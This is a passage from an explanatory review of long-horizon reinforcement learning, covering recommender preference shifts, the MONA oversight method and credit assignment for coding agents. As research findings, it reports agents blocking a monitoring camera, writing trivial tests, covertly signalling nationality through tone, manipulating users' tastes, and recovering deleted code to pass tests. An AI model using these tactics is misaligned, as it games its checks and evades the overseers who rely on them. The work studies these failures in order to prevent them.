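Even a simulator that perfectly reproduced people's immediate ratings would reproduce their liking for flattery. A simulator used to train for slow outcomes must predict how people's lives and preferences change over months, and none of these comparisons tests that.

### A user who becomes easier to please

The experiments with hindsight and simulated conversations support the case for longer horizons. Short-term rewards favored false claims and hasty answers, and looking further ahead corrected some of these faults. Anderson and colleagues also cite families' accounts of users who lost sleep and withdrew from other people over weeks of conversations, rarely because of a single reply. Liang and colleagues also prove that, if people judge outcomes after N steps, the unseen part of the difference between two policies is at most

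γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

This limit shrinks as N grows, but slowly if the learner gives distant outcomes a lot of weight. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per day, 60 days of outcomes still leave up to 54% of the possible difference unobserved.

The objection is that a system rewarded for what users do later can increase its reward by changing them. Suppose an app shows someone one video a day for two days and is rewarded for each minute watched. The user likes documentaries and would watch one for 6 minutes, but a clip about a celebrity feud for only 4. But seeing one feud clip would draw the user in, and they would watch the next for 10 minutes.

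| Shown on both days | Day 1 | Day 2 | Total minutes | Total by the user's original tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Feud clips | 4 | 10 | 14 | 8 |

A one-step learner shows the documentary, which yields 6 minutes on the first day compared with 4 for the clip. A two-step learner counts both days and shows the clip, because its total is 14 minutes and the documentary's is 12. Showing the clip loses 2 minutes on the first day but makes the user easier to please on the second.

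The numbers in the table would be the same if the feud clips were guitar lessons. The user finds the first lesson hard and watches for 4 minutes, but then starts to enjoy playing and watches the second for 10. Here the two-step learner helps the user by offering the lessons, while the one-step learner never offers them. The reward is the same for feud clips and guitar lessons because it measures how long people watch, not why their tastes changed.

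In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users who gradually adopt tastes that suit what they expect to see. The researchers trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another to maximize engagement over a longer run. They then scored each one's recommendations by users' current tastes, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations.

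| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got more engagement by pushing users toward tastes that made their choices more predictable. The one-step recommender also shifted users' tastes, but less.

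The penalty adds the scores from the other two columns to the reward. With it, the long-horizon recommender scored best in both columns, with about 8% less engagement than the ordinary one-step version. So whether a long horizon was harmful or useful depended on the reward. But the penalty also discourages good changes. In the guitar example, adding the score by original tastes gives documentaries 12 + 12 = 24 and lessons 14 + 8 = 22, so the learner would avoid the lessons just as it avoids the feud clips.

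Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that changing users' tastes would increase the recommender's reward. It therefore shows that a long-horizon learner can find such a strategy, but not how often one would work on real services. They also built a model of the simulated users from records of the users' choices, as a real company would have to do. This model put the long-horizon recommender's score at 1.28 when measured by users' original tastes, but the true score was −0.08. It still ranked the recommender with the penalty above the one without it.

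### An overseer who judges the future

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to get useful long-term behavior from a one-step learner. Each action earns its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later:

reward = immediate reward + overseer's estimate of future value.

Training never passes later rewards back to earlier actions. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

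In the video example, an overseer might decide that more feud clips would be worth only 4 to this user and that a second guitar lesson would be worth 10. The first clip then scores 4 + 4 = 8, the documentary 6 + 6 = 12 and the first lesson 4 + 10 = 14, so the learner offers the lesson. If the overseer had expected less than 8 from the second lesson, the learner would have shown the documentary and never discovered the benefit of the lessons.

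Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a Gemini model that first wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program. It earned one reward for writing correct tests and another if its program passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which almost any program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The MONA version earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

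A second test used a grid world in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after the first box. Agents trained over a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, while the one-step agent did not. When the overseer's estimates were poor, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task.

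The overseer must base the estimate on judgment, not on observed outcomes. If the video app tried the feud clip and used the 10 minutes from day two as the estimate, the clip would score 14 again. The researchers found the same effect in a loan task, where one step summarized an application without mentioning nationality and a second step decided whether to approve the loan. In the artificial data, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. When the estimate for a summary came from having a fixed model make the loan decision and scoring the result, the summarizing model learned to signal nationality through its tone.

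For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues criticize hindsight feedback of the kind Liang and colleagues use, though the two groups are mainly worried about different failures. MONA removes the reward for setting up a later success by improper means. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it does not stop a single reply from earning approval through flattery or lies. The false claims in the shopping experiment were of this second kind, and so was most of the bad behavior that Williams and colleagues found. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no clear increase in harm, but their training became unstable, so this is weak evidence that long horizons are safe.

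How well the method works therefore depends largely on who the overseer is. If the overseer is the user, the method is close to training on thumbs-up ratings, and the shopping experiment showed how easily a chatbot can distort a customer's expectations. An independent expert who checks the product list would catch the false claims, but would have to judge a huge number of replies or train a model to do so. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. They suggest better monitoring for now and expect MONA to become useful when systems can find strategies that people can't evaluate.

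## Training agents on long tasks with one final score

A coding agent's success is easier to score than a user's long-term satisfaction, because a computer can run tests on the finished program. But the agent may take hundreds of steps, such as opening files, running commands and editing code, and the tests produce only one score for all of them. The main difficulty is therefore credit assignment, which means working out how much each step contributed to the score. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for language models, describes this as the core bottleneck in training agents.

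### Comparing whole attempts

Many developers use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which became popular after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with it. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets

credit = (score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose two of eight attempts to fix a bug succeed. Successes score 1 and failures 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets a credit of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Every step receives the credit of its whole attempt. If an agent finds the faulty file but then edits it incorrectly, both steps get −0.58, so training discourages finding the file as well as making the bad edit.

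On average, the method still gives more credit to useful steps. If four of the eight attempts found the faulty file, including both successes, the average credit for finding it is (2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58)/4, or +0.58. But each step's credit is noisy because it also reflects luck and mistakes in all the other steps. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when training relies only on a final score between 0 and 1, the upper limit on this noise grows in proportion to the number of steps.

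The agent also learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. If it has a 5% chance of solving a task, 66% of groups of eight attempts contain no success.

### Composer's simulated training

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of this method at production scale. Before releasing the model, Cursor trains it in simulated sessions with the same tools as the real product. The reward depends on whether the code is correct and concise and follows good engineering practice.

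Cursor does not divide by the standard deviation, so the credits in the example would be +0.75 and −0.25. Dividing exaggerates small differences when every attempt succeeds. If four attempts earn 1.00 and four earn 0.99 because of a trivial difference in style, dividing turns credits of +0.005 and −0.005 into +1 and −1, the same credits as if four attempts had failed.

When a long task produces more text than Cursor's Composer model can read at once, the model summarizes its work and continues from the summary. Cassano and Rush explain in *Training Composer for longer horizons* that this allows Cursor to train on tasks with hundreds of actions. The final reward applies to everything the model wrote, including the summaries, so training discourages summaries that lose essential information.

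Cursor also subtracts a penalty for effort, x, which combines the amount of text, the number of tool calls and the number of turns:

penalty = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)].

With invented settings of k = 1 and q = 0.5, raising effort from 3 to 8 adds 2.0 to the penalty, while raising it from 99 to 104 adds about 0.5. The model therefore has a strong incentive to finish easy tasks quickly but can still work at length on hard ones. Other rewards cover communication and coding style. Cursor adds further rewards when it notices the model developing bad habits, such as putting long passages of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal.

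Composer 2 solved 61.3% of the tasks in CursorBench, Cursor's private benchmark, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, the open model it is based on. Cursor also trained the model further on code before the reinforcement learning, so the gain can't all be due to the rewards. But performance on held-out tasks rose steadily during reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that one final reward per attempt can work even for a model with a trillion parameters.

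### Comparing actions from the same situation

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method that finds situations shared by several attempts. It compares what the agent did each time it reached the same situation, uses the comparison to assign credit to individual steps, and adds this to the credit for the whole attempt.

The paper's example is a page of search results in a simulated shop. In one attempt, the agent opens the second item, which is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In another, it clicks to the next page and never finds the product. With an invented discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 1 for the purchase, the discounted rewards are 0.95 for opening the first item, 0.86 for opening the second and 0 for going to the next page. Subtracting the average gives credits of +0.35, +0.26 and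 −0.60. The credits rank the three actions correctly, but opening the wrong item still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from its mistake.

GraphGPO, a later method, joins all the attempts into a map of situations and rewards actions that shorten the path to success. The table combines results from *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) with bug-fixing results from *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, WebShop is the simulated shop, and SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from open-source projects.

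| Tasks solved | ALFWorld | WebShop | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73% | 57% | 58.2% |
| GiGPO | 86–87% | 65–67% | 58.4% |
| GraphGPO | 93% | 77% | 59.9% |

The gains are large on the household and shopping tasks but almost disappear in bug fixing. Cui and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that two attempts rarely leave a large codebase in the same state, so there is little to compare. The GRPO and GiGPO figures for the first two benchmarks come from earlier papers, while Zhang and colleagues ran GraphGPO themselves, so differences in procedure may explain some of the improvement.

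Situations that look the same can also differ in how much of the task is done. In one household task, the agent stands empty-handed at the same countertop before and after moving the object it needs. An action on the second visit will look better simply because the agent is closer to finishing. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare actions only when the recorded progress also matches. Their method outperformed GraphGPO by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points with the older Qwen2.5 models, and by 4 to 5 points in the shop with newer ones.

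Developers can also create a matching situation on purpose. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, save the state of the computer at up to four steps of each attempt, choosing steps where the agent was uncertain and favoring those that changed files. They then restore each state, have the agent take a different action and let it finish the task. The original action's credit is

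score of the original attempt − score of the alternative attempt.

Developers can compare two actions a coding agent might take by copying its working environment and trying each action in its own copy. To do the same for a recommender, they would need to simulate its users. But a single comparison is very noisy. If both actions lead to success 40% of the time, their scores will differ in 48% of comparisons even though the actions are equally good.

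The method solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.4% for GRPO, but used 321 processor-hours instead of 188. GRPO reached only 36.7% when given the same time on the same hardware. However, the method's advantage depends on low overhead for saving, restoring and replaying. In a smaller test with one training run per setting, the advantage disappeared when the researchers quadrupled that overhead.

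### Predicting the final score along the way

A *critic* is a second model that learns a value function, which here predicts the final score from the work so far. The change in its prediction after each step can serve as that step's credit, as in temporal-difference learning. The table shows an invented example of a failed attempt, in which the critic initially predicts a 25% chance of success.

| Step | New prediction | Credit from the critic | Group credit, without division |
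|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the faulty file | 0.60 | +0.35 | −0.25 |
| Edits the wrong function | 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Submits the work and fails | 0 | −0.10 | −0.25 |

With the critic, the useful step gets credit and the bad edit gets most of the blame. But if the critic's predictions are wrong, the credit will be wrong too, and collecting more attempts with the same critic won't correct it. Developers can reduce this bias by giving more weight to the actual final score, but this makes the credit noisier.

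Wei and colleagues compared critics with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, of which 96 used language models. Critics generally did better than GRPO when each update used few attempts. On short mathematics problems, GRPO matched the critic that relied least on its own predictions once each update used 256 attempts. For agents working in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, GRPO needed 2,048 attempts to match it, the largest number tested. This fits the theory that noise is a bigger problem in longer tasks, although the researchers trained each terminal agent only once. Their critics also saw information hidden from the agent, such as reference answers in mathematics, which developers won't always have.

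A critic that predicts after every word fragment nearly doubles the memory and computation needed for training. *Odysseus* (2026), which trains agents to play games lasting over 100 turns, uses a much smaller critic that predicts only once per turn.

*SWE-TRACE* (2026) instead uses a trained model to score a coding agent's intermediate steps against a rubric, and combines these scores with the final test result during training. Two other teams reproduced the method and found similar gains over GRPO on SWE-bench Verified, of 2.3 points (Cui and colleagues) and 2.7 points (Li and colleagues). Adding the replay method raised Li and colleagues' result from 39.1% to 44.9%, so the two kinds of credit seem to provide different information.

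### Text feedback where the error occurred

A score can show that a step was bad, but an error message or a short comment can also explain why. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, turn such feedback into credit by running the same model twice over an attempt it has already written. On the second pass, the model also sees the feedback. Each word fragment gets

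credit = log[probability with feedback / probability without feedback].

Suppose an agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist. Without feedback, the model gives that tool a probability of 0.30 and a valid alternative 0.20. With a list of the available tools, the probabilities become 0.03 and 0.60. The credits are −2.3 for the missing tool and +1.1 for the valid one, so training shifts probability from the missing tool to the valid one. On a set of competitive programming problems, the method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO.

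Cursor used a similar method for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that gets a "Tool not found" error and then makes hundreds of valid tool calls. The error hardly affects the final reward, so Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake and trains the model to act more like it would with the reminder, even when the reminder is absent. This correction applies only to that turn, while the final reward still applies to the whole attempt. Cursor also used the method to improve coding style and communication.

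Cursor doesn't report how much the text feedback helped. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 came third on an independent index of coding agents, close behind versions of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. But Cursor also trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for Composer 2.

In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small customer-service agent with several kinds of feedback. This controlled test showed that the content of the feedback matters a great deal.

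| Training method | Retail tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 27.2% |
| Feedback: a complete successful attempt | 22.5% |
| Feedback: the system's immediate response | 30.4% |
| GRPO, eight attempts per task | 33.2% |
| Feedback: a short diagnosis of each turn, one attempt per task | 34.9% |

The complete solution made the agent worse than it was before training. Liu and colleagues argue that using this solution rewarded the agent for copying actions from the other attempt, even when they didn't suit its own situation. The system's response can also be too vague. When the agent invented a customer's details to look up an account, the system responded only that the user did not exist. A diagnosis written after the whole attempt could point out that the agent should not have tried that lookup.

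The same model wrote the diagnoses, and about a third were wrong or empty. Training the agent to imitate the suggested corrections directly gave only 29.1%. Wrong diagnoses do less damage when used as hints, because the model can partly ignore them.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Intermediate rewards give agents new ways to hack the reward. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 whenever a failing test starts to pass and loses nothing when a test breaks. By breaking and repairing the same test ten times, it can earn 1.0, as much as it would for solving the task. An agent may also fool a learned judge by making a useless step look careful.

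*Potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, avoids this by rewarding changes in a measure of progress. The measure, Φ, is called a *potential*, and each step earns an extra

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole attempt of T steps, the intermediate values cancel and the discounted extras add up to γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state). If the developer sets Φ to zero at the end, only −Φ(starting state) remains. The agent can't influence that amount, so the extras cannot change which policy is best. RUDDER also protects the best policy by keeping each attempt's total unchanged.

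With a potential of 0.1 per passing test and no discounting, the agent loses 0.1 when it breaks a test and gains 0.1 when it repairs it. The guarantee holds for any potential, even a poor one based on a learned judge, although a poor potential may slow learning. The guarantee assumes the agent maximizes its total reward, and it doesn't ensure training will find the best policy.

Cui and colleagues base their SWE-MILE method on this idea. For bug fixing, the potential combines the share of relevant files the agent has seen, with a weight of 0.05, and a test score with a weight of 0.2. The test score is

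share of target tests fixed − 0.1 if any other test has broken − 0.5 × share of other tests broken.

If an edit fixes two of four target tests but breaks five of 100 other tests, the score is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.375, and the edit earns 0.075. The tests run in a copy of the environment while the agent keeps working, so they add only about two seconds per attempt. Each step also gets a small share of the credit for later progress.

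SWE-MILE solved 63.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 59.4% for the same system without the progress rewards. The average number of turns fell from 116 to 82. But the method needs a list of the relevant files and tests that reveal partial progress. Developers have these for training tasks but often lack them for real requests.

SWE-MILE also lacks the full guarantee, because it doesn't remove the potential at the end. Suppose a cautious strategy always fixes half of the target tests, while a risky one fixes all of them 8% of the time and none otherwise. Counting only the final score and the test potential, the cautious strategy earns 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and the risky one averages 0.08 × 1.2 = 0.096. An agent that maximized this total would choose the cautious strategy, even though it never solves the task.

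For tasks that involve writing whole programs, Cui and colleagues also limit the change that counts in one step to a loss of six tests or a gain of three. This limit can prevent losses and later gains from canceling out. An agent could break 20 tests at once, lose credit for only six, and then repair them three at a time to earn credit for all 20. SWE-MILE is less exposed to this trick than a learner that maximizes the total, because each step gets only a small share of the credit for later repairs, so breaking the tests still earns a penalty. Cui and colleagues don't report any agent doing this.

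No form of shaping corrects a flawed final score. To create tasks for Composer 2.5, Cursor had an agent remove a feature from a working program, then trained the model to rebuild it and pass the original tests. The model once recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing programming interface. Cursor found these workarounds with automated monitoring, but they would have counted as successes under the tests alone.

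### After the tests pass

Passing tests is also weak evidence of how easily someone else could change the code six months later. Cursor criticizes public benchmarks for measuring mainly whether code works, and its own evaluations also cover readability and comment quality. Its benchmark tasks are larger, with a median of 181 changed lines compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. These evaluations are better proxies for maintainability, but they still measure the code when it is new. Cursor's rewards from live users also come too early to reflect later maintenance.

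Benchmark experiments can't measure maintenance directly, because nobody uses or extends the code after the tests have run. The closest evidence comes from the studies of open-source projects that tracked how soon programmers modified code written by agents and by people. But these studies don't measure how difficult the modifications were, and a line may stay unchanged because it is good or because programmers are afraid to change it. They also compare existing tools, so they can't show whether a different training reward would have produced code easier to maintain.

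In a more direct experiment, researchers would train two versions of an agent with different rewards, then wait several months and ask programmers who had not seen the code to extend each version's work. They could compare the hours spent and the new bugs introduced. For a faster signal, developers could have a second agent add a feature immediately and include its success in the first agent's reward. That would favor code that is easy for agents to extend, so researchers would still have to check whether it was easy for people too.
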